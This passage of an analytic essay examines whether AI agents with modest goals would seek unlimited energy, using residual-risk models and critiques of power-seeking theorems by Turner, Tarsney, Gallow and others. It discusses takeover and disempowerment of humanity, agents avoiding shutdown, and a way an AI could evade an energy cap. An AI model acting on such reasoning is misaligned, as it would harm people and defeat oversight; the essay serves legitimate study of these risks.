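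Leverage therefore weakens the unlimited-pursuit claim if "acquiring" free energy means owning it, since an agent may do better to leave the oil with a shipping line that already has the ships and crews. But leverage does not weaken the claim that an agent with an open-ended goal will want ever more influence over how free energy is used. An agent with a satiable goal, such as getting one crate to Rotterdam, needs only enough influence to meet that goal, which in this case means one booking.

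## Does any remaining risk of failure justify acquiring more?

After an agent has booked its crate onto a ship to Rotterdam, the ship could still sink. Residual risk is the chance that a goal has failed, or will fail, even though the agent has done what the goal seemed to require. Almost every goal carries some residual risk. If more free energy could always reduce this risk a little, even an agent with a very modest goal would have a reason to keep acquiring energy. This is the best argument for the step from needing some energy to wanting unlimited energy, because it applies even if the agent's goal doesn't call for an unlimited amount of anything.

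### Checking without end

Bostrom uses the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications, and to fix any mistakes. It could then run a second and third batch of tests. Each batch would help far less than the one before, but Bostrom thinks the agent would continue as long as the extra resources had no relevant drawback and it had nothing better to do.

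MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk Soares gave at Google, uses the example of the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in the film *Fantasia*. The broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so it gains nothing by overfilling it. But if the broom has resources to spare and is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares traces the problem to the instruction to maximise the expected score, which makes a limited goal open-ended.

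Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to the AI that wants one car to be red. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI which is never certain of success will prefer to spend the universe's resources on "tiny increments of confidence". They add that an AI might want to protect something until the end of time, and so build defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

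*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports part of this argument with a short theorem. If an agent gains new options, and its old ones stay available at the same value and no extra cost, its best plan cannot get worse, because it can ignore the new options. But its best plan may not improve, and according to the paper, acquiring real resources takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and may provoke a response.

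Bostrom explains in another footnote that, in standard models, the value of information is how much it improves the agent's decisions. This value is never negative, but it is zero if the information would never change a decision. So another test of the paperclips is useful only if the agent would act on a bad result.

Suppose the batch has a 1% chance of being faulty, and each test catches 90% of the remaining faults, which the agent then repairs. The first test adds 0.009 to the probability of success, the second adds 0.0009, and the third adds 0.00009. All later tests together, even infinitely many, add at most 0.00001, so an agent with anything else worth doing would soon stop testing.

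### How quickly the risk falls

A simple model shows how much energy an agent might acquire to reduce a remaining risk of failure. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent starts with a 1% risk of failure. It can reduce that risk by using E gigajoules for tests, spares or guards. For each gigajoule, the agent gives up something it values at c. If c is 10⁻⁶, it values what it gives up as much as a one-in-a-million chance of success. The agent stops when the next gigajoule would reduce the risk by no more than c.

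If the risk falls exponentially, as 0.01 × e^(−E), the best amount is

E = ln(0.01/c)

If it falls more slowly, as 0.01/(1 + E), the best amount is

E = √(0.01/c) − 1

| Cost of one gigajoule | Best amount if risk falls exponentially | Best amount if risk falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.2 GJ | 99 GJ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 16.1 GJ | about 3,160 GJ |
| 10⁻¹² | 23.0 GJ | about 100,000 GJ |

More energy always reduces the risk in both columns. But when energy becomes a thousand times cheaper, the agent in the middle column wants only another 6.9 gigajoules, while the agent in the last column wants about 32 times as much as before. Even the agent in the last column would want a full year of the Sun's output only if a gigajoule cost less than about 7 × 10⁻⁵³. At that cost, the agent in the middle column, whose risk falls exponentially, would want about 115 gigajoules, enough to run an average American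 home for three years.

Adding spares reduces the risk of failure very quickly when the possible faults are unrelated. Suppose the agent needs at least 32 good paperclips, and each one it makes has a 1% chance of being faulty, regardless of the others. If it makes exactly 32, it has a 28% chance of falling short. If it makes 40, the chance of having fewer than 32 good ones is about two in ten billion. The eight spares take about 160,000 joules to make, which an electric kettle uses in little more than a minute.

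The slower curve describes faults that differ in how hard they are to find. Testing removes the easy ones first, and the faults that survive are the stubborn ones, so each further gigajoule removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. Let λ be the rate at which testing finds a given fault, so that the fault survives E gigajoules of testing with probability e^(−λE). If λ varies according to an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the average probability of survival is

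∫ e^(−λE) e^(−λ) dλ = 1/(1 + E)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The same calculation applies to an agent with a single possible fault if it doesn't know how hard that fault is to find. This helps the defenders of the argument, because an agent may well be uncertain about its own mistakes in this way.

### When energy costs almost nothing

Bostrom's self-copying probes would let an agent acquire energy with almost no effort beyond building and launching the first successful probe.

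If an agent must use energy on a one-off launch to acquire more, it has to weigh the whole launch against all its remaining risk, rather than judge each extra gigajoule separately. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 450,000 gigajoules, not counting the energy used to build it or slow it down.

If the risk falls exponentially, an agent that has acquired its best amount of energy has a remaining risk of exactly c, and removing that risk is worth one gigajoule to it. However small c is, the agent would never spend 450,000 gigajoules to remove the risk. It would launch a probe only if the launch took less than one gigajoule, which limits the probe's mass to about two milligrams.

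The result is different if the risk falls slowly. The remaining risk is then √(0.01c), and as energy gets cheaper, it shrinks more slowly than the cost of the launch. The launch becomes worthwhile once a gigajoule costs less than about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, if the energy the probes collect would remove nearly all the remaining risk. So with Bostrom's probes, an agent with a modest goal could go from wanting a few hundred thousand gigajoules to wanting every star in reach.

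Discounting the future does little to stop most agents from acquiring more. Bostrom replies that discounting shrinks the future costs and benefits of a probe alike. This leaves out only a constant factor, which matters if there is a long wait between launching a probe and getting anything back. Suppose the wait is ten years. An agent that halves the value of a result for each year of delay would count the benefit at about a thousandth of its full value. The probe could still be worth launching, because a star gives off vastly more energy than the launch takes. If the agent halved the value every week, the factor would be less than 10⁻¹⁵⁶, and all the energy in the observable universe could not make up for the wait.

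### When getting energy is itself a risk

So far the model assumes that acquiring energy never makes failure more likely. In practice, an agent that takes energy could get into a conflict, attract attention or cause an accident. Suppose each gigajoule it acquires adds 0.001 to the probability of failure.

Even if energy is free, an agent now does best with 2.3 gigajoules if its risk of failure would otherwise fall exponentially, and with 2.2 if it would fall slowly. If the agent whose risk falls slowly took 99 gigajoules, the best amount at a cost of 10⁻⁶, it would add almost 10 percentage points to its risk, about ten times the risk it started with.

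Both agents would stop at about 2 gigajoules even without scruples, because they want only to succeed and acquiring more would make success less likely. An agent that is already 99% sure of success also has little to gain from more energy. Tarsney makes a related point about "easy to please" agents, which find most outcomes nearly as good as the best one. They want power mainly to guard against a few very bad outcomes, so they have a reason not to seek it if doing so is likely to cause one of those outcomes.

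Acquiring more could also endanger something else the agent cares about. Soares gives a longer list of scores to represent what Mickey wants, including −10 if the workshop floods and −1,000,000 if someone dies. With these scores, a broom that was 99.9% sure of success would have at most 0.001 to gain from more water. It would stop if fetching that water added more than one in ten thousand to the chance of a flood, or one in a billion to the chance of a death. But Soares explains that Mickey's program leaves these penalties out, and that people care about far more things than anyone has managed to write down.

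Defenders can reply that a superintelligence would risk very little by acquiring energy. In the model, a risk of 10⁻¹² per gigajoule has the same effect as a cost of 10⁻¹², so the agent would again want 23 gigajoules or about 100,000, depending on how quickly energy reduced its original risk of failure.

The risk might also disappear once an agent had overcome everyone who could oppose it. Suppose it could try to seize everything, where success would remove all remaining risk and failure would ruin the goal. If it instead takes its best modest amount, its total risk of failure is about 0.33% when the original risk falls exponentially and 0.53% when it falls slowly. It would therefore try to seize everything if the chance of failing was below that figure. An agent that was already nearly certain to achieve its goal would refuse a gamble that succeeded 99% of the time, but might accept one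 that succeeded 99.9% of the time.

Tarsney says it would be very interesting to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. He adds that this requires well-founded assumptions about the agent's goals and the risks it faces, which nobody has for future AI systems. The thresholds above apply only to the invented agent.

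In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith discusses a later version of Bostrom's example, in which an AI takes over the world to make sure it has made at least one paperclip. He thinks the example's silliness shows how "free" Bostrom imagines a takeover to be. Someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure they get it, and would reject the plan at once if they did.

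Carlsmith then imagines an agent that wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with its family. Taking over the world would require a month of hacking and building, so the agent would do better to stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. Carlsmith points out that supposing the agent could take over without leaving its family means assuming even greater powers than before.

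His example depends on the agent having something better to do, and Bostrom assumes that it doesn't. An agent that cared only about its paperclip would lose nothing by spending the month, and only the danger of the attempt could deter it.

### Doubts that energy cannot remove

The agent's own checks might also be flawed, perhaps because it has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, so that every test it designs gives the wrong answer. Repeating the tests would never reveal this. Spare paperclips wouldn't help either, because they would all have the same fault.

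Suppose a tenth of the agent's 1% risk comes from a flaw of this sort, and the rest falls exponentially as it spends energy. If the agent stops acquiring energy once more would reduce the risk by less than 10⁻⁶ per gigajoule, it will acquire 9.1 gigajoules, slightly less than the 9.2 it would want if all the risk were removable. The remaining 0.1% doubt is permanent, but it gives the agent no reason to acquire anything. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore wrong to suggest that permanent uncertainty is enough to make an AI want everything. The AI must also expect more energy to reduce its uncertainty.

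Bostrom mentions a much larger doubt of this kind. A superintelligence might think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. If so, the other superintelligence produces everything the first one observes, including its test results. Bostrom says this could give the agent various reasons for action, depending on what sort of simulation it thinks it is in.

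Readers of *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, argued in the comments about whether an AI could tell if it was in a simulation. One suggested an experiment with two facing mirrors, since a simulation would stop calculating the reflections after a certain number. Another replied that the AI would first have to know how light behaves in the real world. A third compared nested simulations to Russian dolls and said the AI could never tell whether it had reached the outermost one, so it would never know when it was safe to turn against its makers. Such doubt could make an agent more cautious about seizing energy, because its makers might be watching to see whether it did.

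A defender could answer that an agent doesn't know in advance which doubts it can remove. It could use more energy to build a checker of a completely different design, or to check its own reasoning for mistakes. If such a project had one chance in a thousand of removing a 0.1% risk, it would reduce the expected risk of failure by 10⁻⁶. This is a good reply if energy is easy enough to get. However, a checker that the agent designs may share the agent's misunderstanding, and each project that finds nothing gives the agent less reason to expect the next one to find something.

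### Guarding something forever

The argument is stronger for defence than for checking. An agent can check its past work until almost nothing is left to find, but a car that is red today could be repainted blue next year. Even a tiny danger becomes serious over a long enough time. If an unguarded car has a one-in-a-million chance of being repainted each year, the chance that someone repaints it within a million years is 63%.

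This still doesn't mean that the agent wants unlimited energy, because guarding something against a steady danger takes a certain amount of energy per year. Suppose using x gigajoules a year would reduce the yearly risk of failure to 10⁻⁶ × e^(−x), and the agent considers using a gigajoule as bad as adding 10⁻¹² to that risk. The best rate is then 13.8 gigajoules a year, or about 440 watts. At that rate, guarding the car for five billion years would take about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in seven minutes.

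These figures suit dangers like rust and vandals, which don't respond to the agent's defences. A rival civilisation could bring more weapons. Suppose there is a probability p that a rival attacks with A gigajoules, and the rival then wins with probability A/(A + D), where D is the energy the agent has put into defence. The agent's risk is pA/(A + D), which falls in the same slow way as in the earlier model, and its best defence is

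D = √(pA/c) − A

or nothing, if that is negative.

If p is 1% and A is 10²⁵ gigajoules, about what the Sun emits in ten months, the first gigajoule of defence reduces the agent's risk by only 10⁻²⁷. If the drawback of acquiring each gigajoule is greater than that reduction, the agent does best with no defence at all. If the drawback is a hundredth of that reduction, the agent wants 9 × 10²⁵ gigajoules, even if its only goal is to keep one car red. That is nine times what the rival has, and more than seven years of the Sun's entire output.

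Distant rivals can justify acquiring energy on the scale of stars, provided that the agent gives up very little to get it. An agent that had no idea how strong its rivals might be could never be sure that it had enough. The defenders' case is strongest here, and I see no way to rule it out on the grounds that the agent's goal is modest.

But building the defences could be dangerous. Self-copying probes might draw the attention of a rival that would otherwise never have noticed the agent. Bostrom writes that when a superintelligence is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

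The agent must also care about the very distant future. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, a failure in a thousand years matters to it only about a twenty-thousandth as much as a failure today. Carlsmith considers this requirement a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the whole future of the universe. Developers have reason to build AI systems that plan fairly far ahead, for example to make money over the next year, but that is no reason to expect a system to guard something for millions of years.

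People are much closer than any aliens, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to see them as a source of threats. An agent that wanted little energy might still disempower humanity to protect a red car. It would try only if it saw more danger in leaving people alone than in attacking them.

### Saving for a bad year

Economists study a similar problem in people's savings. Nobody knows for certain what they will earn next year, and a larger reserve would nearly always make them a little safer. Saving for this reason is called precautionary saving, and people who do it don't usually save everything they can.

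Suppose someone earns 100 this year, gets no interest on savings and cares equally about this year and next. Suppose also that each doubling of their spending in a year adds the same amount to their utility. If they are certain to earn 100 next year, they save nothing. If they are equally likely to earn 50 or 150, they do best to save about 11. Even if they are equally likely to earn nothing or 200, they save only about 37, because every unit they save is one they can't spend this year.

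Risk doesn't make everyone save more. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1990) introduced a measure of the precautionary motive's strength, which depends on the shape of the utility function. If the marginal value of money falls in a straight line as wealth rises, the motive is absent. For the person in the example, its strength halves each time their wealth doubles. An agent with the same utility function would have a weaker precautionary motive as it acquired more.

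People who dislike risk but would also rather spend sooner than later can have a definite savings target. According to Carroll (1992), they try to save when their wealth is below the target, because prudence outweighs impatience, and plan to spend some of it when it is above the target, because impatience outweighs prudence. Economists call these savings a buffer stock.

A target isn't guaranteed, however. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, prove that an individual has one, under the other assumptions of their model, if

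the average of (Rβ)^(1/γ) / G is less than 1

Here R is one plus the interest rate, β is the weight the person gives to next year compared with this year, γ is their aversion to risk, and G is the factor by which their long-run income grows, including random changes. Ignoring the random changes, an interest rate of 3%, a β of 0.96, a γ of 2 and income growth of 3% give 0.965, so there is a target. Raising the interest rate to 10% and β to 1 gives 1.018, and the condition no longer prevents wealth from growing without bound relative to income. Even when there is a target, it is a ratio of wealth to income, so a person whose income keeps growing will want ever larger savings.

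The comparison with people shows that uncertainty about the future need not lead to unlimited saving. But people stop saving because they want to spend, and an AI that cared only about 32 finished paperclips might have nothing else to spend its energy on. If it were also patient and could easily turn energy into more energy, it would resemble the saver with no target.

Designers could give such an AI a reason to stop by making energy use count against its score. At a penalty of 10⁻⁶ per gigajoule, the agent whose risk falls exponentially would stop at 9.2 gigajoules. A reader of *Superintelligence 12* proposed a similar measure, a limit on the energy an AI may spend or the matter it may move. The reader recognised that the limit would have to cover everything under the AI's control. If it covered only the AI's own electricity, the AI could stay within the limit by persuading people to do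 the checking and guarding with their electricity instead.

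## Do the theorems on power-seeking say how much an agent would take?

Several researchers have tried to prove that capable agents would seek resources or power, instead of arguing from examples. Most of their theorems are about whether an agent would rather have more or less, and none shows how much agents in general would take. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent does take everything within reach, but only because they gave it an open-ended goal.

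### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions require certain resources, and an action can consume, return or produce resources. Resources can be energy, matter, machines or techniques. The agent values the final state of each region, adds up these values, and follows a plan with the highest possible total.

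Suppose every state of region h, where people live, has the same value to the agent. The agent would then act in h only to get resources to use elsewhere.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every step returns at least the resources it was given, and some step produces new ones. The standard example is a solar panel, which takes energy to build and later repays it. (Strictly, a panel fits the definition only if one time step is long enough to include the repayment.) Two theorems describe when the agent will help itself to a cheap lunch in h:

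- Theorem 1: if the lunch uses only resources that some best plan isn't using in other regions, then at least one best plan takes resources from h.
- Theorem 2: if the resources from h would also allow a strictly better outcome in the other regions than the agent could reach without them, then every best plan takes resources from h.

To prove Theorem 1, we add the lunch to a best plan that takes nothing from h. The other regions end up exactly as before, and the agent doesn't care about h, so the new plan is equally good. For Theorem 2, the lunch makes possible an outcome with a higher total than any plan that takes nothing from h, so no such plan can be a best plan.

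The agent therefore may take from h under Theorem 1 but must do so under Theorem 2. When only Theorem 1 applies, the agent has no reason to take from h and no reason not to, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which of several equally good plans it would choose.

### Burning bits for energy

Their example is the Bit Universe. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X forever and yields one unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Ordered bits are therefore a store of free energy. (Flipping a bit takes more energy here than in real physics, where a reversible computer could flip a bit of known value with almost no loss.) The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and may value 1s more in some regions than in others.

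Suppose there are two regions, home and h, with ten bits each. The home bits all start as 0, the agent starts with no energy, and it cares only about home. Using home alone, it can burn five bits and turn the other five into 1s. If it burns all ten bits in h instead, it can turn all ten home bits into 1s. Ten 1s at home are better than five, so Theorem 2 applies, and in this case every best plan burns every bit in h.

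Similarly, whenever the other regions start with at least as many 0s as h has bits, the agent burns all the bits in h, or all but one. If it left two, it could improve its plan by burning one of them to set a remaining 0 elsewhere, or by burning them in place of a bit it had sacrificed in a region it cares about.

Although the agent cares about h, it will still turn bits there into 1s or burn them for energy, leaving at most one 0. People who live in h might want its bits arranged in a more complicated way.

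### The same universe with a goal that can be met

In the next case, only the goal changes. The agent now wants at least k of the ten home bits to be 1. Reaching k is worth 1, falling short is worth 0, and 1s beyond k add no value. The model needs a separate value for each region, and this goal fits because it concerns only the home region.

If k is 4, the agent can burn four home bits, turn four others into 1s, and have two left over. Energy from h can't improve on this, so the condition for Theorem 2 fails. Theorem 1 still holds, with one best plan that burns bits in h and another that never uses them.

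| Goal for the ten home bits | Fewest bits that a best plan burns in h | Most bits that a best plan burns in h |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 0 | 10 |
| At least 5 | 0 | 10 |
| At least 6 | 2 | 10 |
| At least 8 | 6 | 10 |
| As many as possible | 10 | 10 |

The physics is the same in every row: burning a bit yields one unit, and flipping a bit uses one. Only the goal differs, so the agent's unlimited appetite in the original example came from its goal. Theorem 2 applies to the goals in the rows for 6 and 8, but it guarantees only that the agent takes something, not how much.

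The difference matters most when the agent has even a slight preference for leaving h alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a third theorem about agents that care about h up to some limit. Such an agent still takes from h if the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. In the original example the gain is five extra 1s, so the agent spares h only if it values an untouched h more than five home bits. With a goal of at least four 1s the gain is zero, so any preference for leaving h alone is enough for the agent to spare it.

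The changed goal also lends some support to Tipler, whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to refute. He claimed in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They answer that plentiful energy elsewhere doesn't stop an agent from taking ours too, unless the losses from taking it would outweigh the gains. That is correct for an agent that wants as many 1s as possible, but if the agent wants four, Tipler is right that plentiful energy elsewhere removes the need to take ours.

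However, the model is deterministic, which makes the modest goal look safer than it might be. Suppose that each attempt to set a bit fails 10% of the time and still uses up its energy. An agent that wants four 1s can burn six home bits to make six attempts, which gives it a 98.4% chance of success. Ten more attempts, powered by bits in h, could reduce the risk of failure from 1.6% to about four in a hundred billion. Every best plan now includes burning bits in h if the home attempts produce fewer than four 1s. But the agent loses nothing by making the home attempts first, and 98.4% of the time it won't need the bits in h.

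Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects to another simplification, which is that nothing in the model can harm the agent. A real agent that stripped a region of its resources might lose its source of spare parts.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the theorems correct but unsurprising. He compares how an agent with no concern for people would treat them to how he treats coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning. He also points out that the agent is given its weight on the human region, presumably by its designers, and that resources would go towards people if that weight were high. But an agent with a high weight on h would fill it with 1s whether or not people wanted them, so designers would have to get the content of the agent's concern right as well as its strength. Thorstad's other suggestions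 include bounded utility, and the goal of at least four 1s is a simple case of it.

### Keeping options open

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward, where later rewards may count for less.

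Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. To calculate it, take many reward functions, find the best the agent could do under each, and average the results. (The formula leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and rescales the total so that it doesn't grow with the length of the future.)

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, and on average that state is worth 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. With n states to settle in, all reachable in one step, the average is

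power = n/(n + 1)

| States the agent can settle in | Power | Gain from one more state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |

More options always help, but by less and less. Gains must shrink in roughly this way whenever rewards have an upper limit, because power can never exceed the highest possible reward. The figures are averages over goals, so a particular agent might still gain a lot from its hundredth option. Even so, the paper's measure of power does not support the idea that each further option is worth as much as the last.

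The theorems don't depend on any particular probabilities. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, when rewards are shuffled among the states, it holds in at least as many arrangements as its opposite does. Suppose a very patient agent can either be switched off or stay on and settle in one of nine other states, and all ten states have different rewards. If we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, the "off" state gets the highest reward in one-tenth of the arrangements, and the agent does better by staying on in the rest. The general theorem is that an agent tends to prefer the larger of two sets of possible futures if it contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled.

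"Tends to" allows for ties, and satiable goals produce many of them. Suppose five of the ten states would satisfy the agent completely and the other five not at all. Staying on is then always one of its best choices, but in half of the shufflings being switched off is equally good, so the agent may keep its options open but doesn't need to, as in the Bit Universe.

Free energy does not appear in the theorems. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gain power by gathering resources, at the expense of any other agents around them. That is plausible if more energy makes more futures possible. But a preference for more futures does not determine how many an agent would make sacrifices to get, or whether it must take them from anyone else.

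### Three objections to counting goals

Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe requires that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues show that agents tend to avoid being switched off, which explains why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop, but not why an agent would be dangerous in the first place. An agent could also seek power in their sense with harmless aims, for example by trying to get into the best possible position to save whales.

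His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

A defender could accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. The more natural answer is that a sensible agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally because they are much alike. Thorstad sympathises with this answer but points out that anyone who gives it can no longer rely on counting states. If a thousand ways of counting sheep are worth no more than one, the number of states open to an agent is a poor guide to what it will do.

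The same problem arises with free energy. An agent may be able to reach more states with eleven joules than with ten, but if it needs only five, it could regard the extra states as another Dreamland. How much it gains from the extra joule depends on its goal, which a count of states doesn't take into account.

The third objection is that shuffled goals have no effect on behaviour. An agent that values being switched off at 3 and nothing else at more than 2 will choose to be switched off. Most shufflings of its values would make it resist, but it acts on the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmail is added at −150 and murder at −500, more shufflings of his values favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

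This is a strong objection if training gives AI agents roughly the goals their designers intend. It is weaker if nobody can tell which goals an agent has learned, because shuffling is one way to represent that ignorance. Turner and colleagues recognise the gap and say they expect later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

### What Tarsney's version adds

Tarsney wants a result that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning or on regions with special rules. He assumes a finite set of at least three outcomes and an agent that maximises expected utility. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, and an agent's position is the set of lotteries its strategies could bring about. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, each corner of which makes one outcome certain, and the agent's position is an area inside the triangle.

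He then imagines an agent with random goals. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled, no range of utilities is impossible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. If two options are equally good, it chooses between them at random. His first two propositions cover two ways of having more power:

- Proposition 1: if one position includes every lottery in another and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger one.
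- Proposition 2: if the larger position extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is certain to choose the larger one.

Proposition 1 is weak because many agents may have no use for the extra lotteries. If 10% of random agents gain from them, those agents always choose the larger position and the other 90% toss a coin, so on average 55% of all agents choose the larger position. The agent that wants four 1s in the Bit Universe would be among that 90%. Proposition 2 doesn't apply to it, or to the gum buyer who is sure of keeping a dollar.

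Only Proposition 2 might cover free energy, and it would need the idealisation that Tarsney admits. Energy helps with every possible end only if no end is already secure and none is easier to reach with less energy.

Even where Proposition 2 applies at every level, the risk an agent will accept to gain more energy can shrink quickly. Suppose it cares about only one outcome, and each doubling of its energy halves the chance of missing that outcome. It would accept up to a 5.3% risk of complete failure to go from a 90% chance of success to 95%, but only a 0.05% risk to go from 99.9% to 99.95%. It prefers more energy in both cases, but the second preference would rarely lead it to do anything dangerous.

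Many choices don't fit either proposition, because each option improves some chances and worsens others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every case and still predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two positions. The protection position lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The boost position lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, leaving about 8.3% for each of the others.

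| What the agent wants | Chance of success with protection | Chance of success with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome | 100% | 92% |
| To reach one wonderful outcome | 11% | 25% |

Neither position gives more power in general. An agent might face the same kind of choice with free energy, between keeping a small, secure supply and fighting for a large one. Which it prefers depends on whether it cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes or reaching the best ones.

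The difficulty disappears as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every possible lottery, so every maximiser likes it at least as much as any alternative. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, which is why Tarsney finds his results most informative about agents with a good chance of reaching it.

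This may be the most worrying result, because "any outcome" includes those that require all the energy within reach, so absolute power would mean controlling all of it. But an agent doesn't need absolute power to get what it wants. If its present position already gives it a 99.99% chance of its favourite outcome, absolute power can raise its expected utility by at most 0.01% of the difference between its best and worst outcomes. It would try to take absolute power only if doing so required almost no sacrifice and was almost certain to work.

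Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with any topping the others suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Free energy is different, because two agents can't use the same joule. Once agents can't find any unclaimed supply, one that wants more may have to leave others with less.

### Random desires without a taste for resources

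In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses a similar method but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Each complete way the world could turn out, including what Sia does along the way, gets a value. The values are independent, and each is as likely to be above the average as below it.

It follows that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. Taking a power station is no more likely to appeal to her than leaving it alone, if those are her only options. With more options she does show some biases. Gallow finds three:

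- She tends to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions, she tends to keep her present desires.
- She tends to choose acts that could give her more choices later.

The first bias comes from averaging. If an act leads to one known result, its expected utility is a single random number, which may be far above average. If it could lead to any of a hundred equally likely results, its expected utility is the average of a hundred random numbers, which is probably close to the middle. So when Sia compares several acts, the one with a known result is more likely to rank highest. It is also more likely to rank lowest, but that doesn't affect her choice.

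To illustrate the third bias, suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for a hundred days and must take exactly one. There is a 1% chance that today's prize is her favourite, so there is a 99% chance that she waits.

Gallow shows that an agent can favour having more choices later without favouring resources. Suppose Sia can either stay safely alive, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and be offered the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so if Sia's desires are picked at random, she is biased towards it, even though it might kill her. Seizing energy could be similar. It might give Sia more choices later, but a struggle with the energy's owners would leave a lot to chance. Her bias towards having more choices would then favour seizing the energy, while her bias against leaving things to chance would count against it.

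Gallow also objects to the assumption that a superintelligence would give up very little to acquire resources. What counts as a loss to an agent depends on what the agent wants, so this assumes something about what Sia wants. If she only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. The objection is fair, but once Sia's goal is fixed, better technology can still reduce the time and energy she gives up for each further joule.

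A commenter on Gallow's draft complained that none of its models includes acts like developing technology or gathering resources. An agent does these things to put itself in a better position later, and we can't use a model without such acts to find out whether most agents would do them. Gallow replied that the proofs apply to every decision, including long sequences of acts. If Sia can commit herself to a complete plan, then for any two plans she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

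The commenter answered that this compares the wrong things. If enough of the good plans begin by improving technology, Sia's best plan might begin that way nearly every time, even if any single plan of that kind is no more likely to appeal to her than any single plan of another kind.

That depends on how Sia's desires are drawn. Suppose she has ten turns to move along a line and cares only where she ends up. She can move one step left or right each turn, or spend the first turn getting an engine that moves her ten steps at a time. She can finish in eleven places without the engine and ten with it. If how much she likes each place is independent of how much she likes the others, the engine gives her no advantage.

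Now suppose instead that she likes places near each other about equally. The eleven places she can reach on foot are all within ten steps of where she started, so she likes them about equally. The ten she can reach with the engine are twenty steps apart, and eight of them are out of reach on foot. Her favourite will be one of those eight about 80% of the time, so she will usually want the engine.

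The commenter admitted that the answer depends "a little" on how desires are drawn, but in this example it depends almost entirely on that. Gallow's assumption ignores the fact that, under most goals people can name, similar outcomes have similar value. A world with 1,000 paperclips is more like a world with 1,001 than a world with none, and an agent that cares about paperclips will value the first two similarly. So the commenter has a good case that resources would appeal to many agents more often than Gallow's results suggest. But valuing similar outcomes similarly can also make an agent satiable, if it values 1,000 paperclips almost exactly as much as a million.

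### Direction and amount

| Result | Direction of the agent's choices | Amount it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Theorem 1 | It may take from a region it doesn't care about | Possibly nothing |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Theorem 2 | It must take from that region if this improves the outcome elsewhere | Something, but the theorem sets no figure |
| Bit Universe with an open-ended goal | It takes from that region | All of the region's bits, or all but one |
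| Turner and colleagues | Most shuffled goals favour having more options, or are indifferent | None given, and resource accumulation is only a conjecture |
| Tarsney, Proposition 2 | Every maximiser with a preference between outcomes wants more all-round control | None given, and the gain shrinks as control nears completeness |
| Gallow | Random desires favour later choices, but not resources as such | None given |

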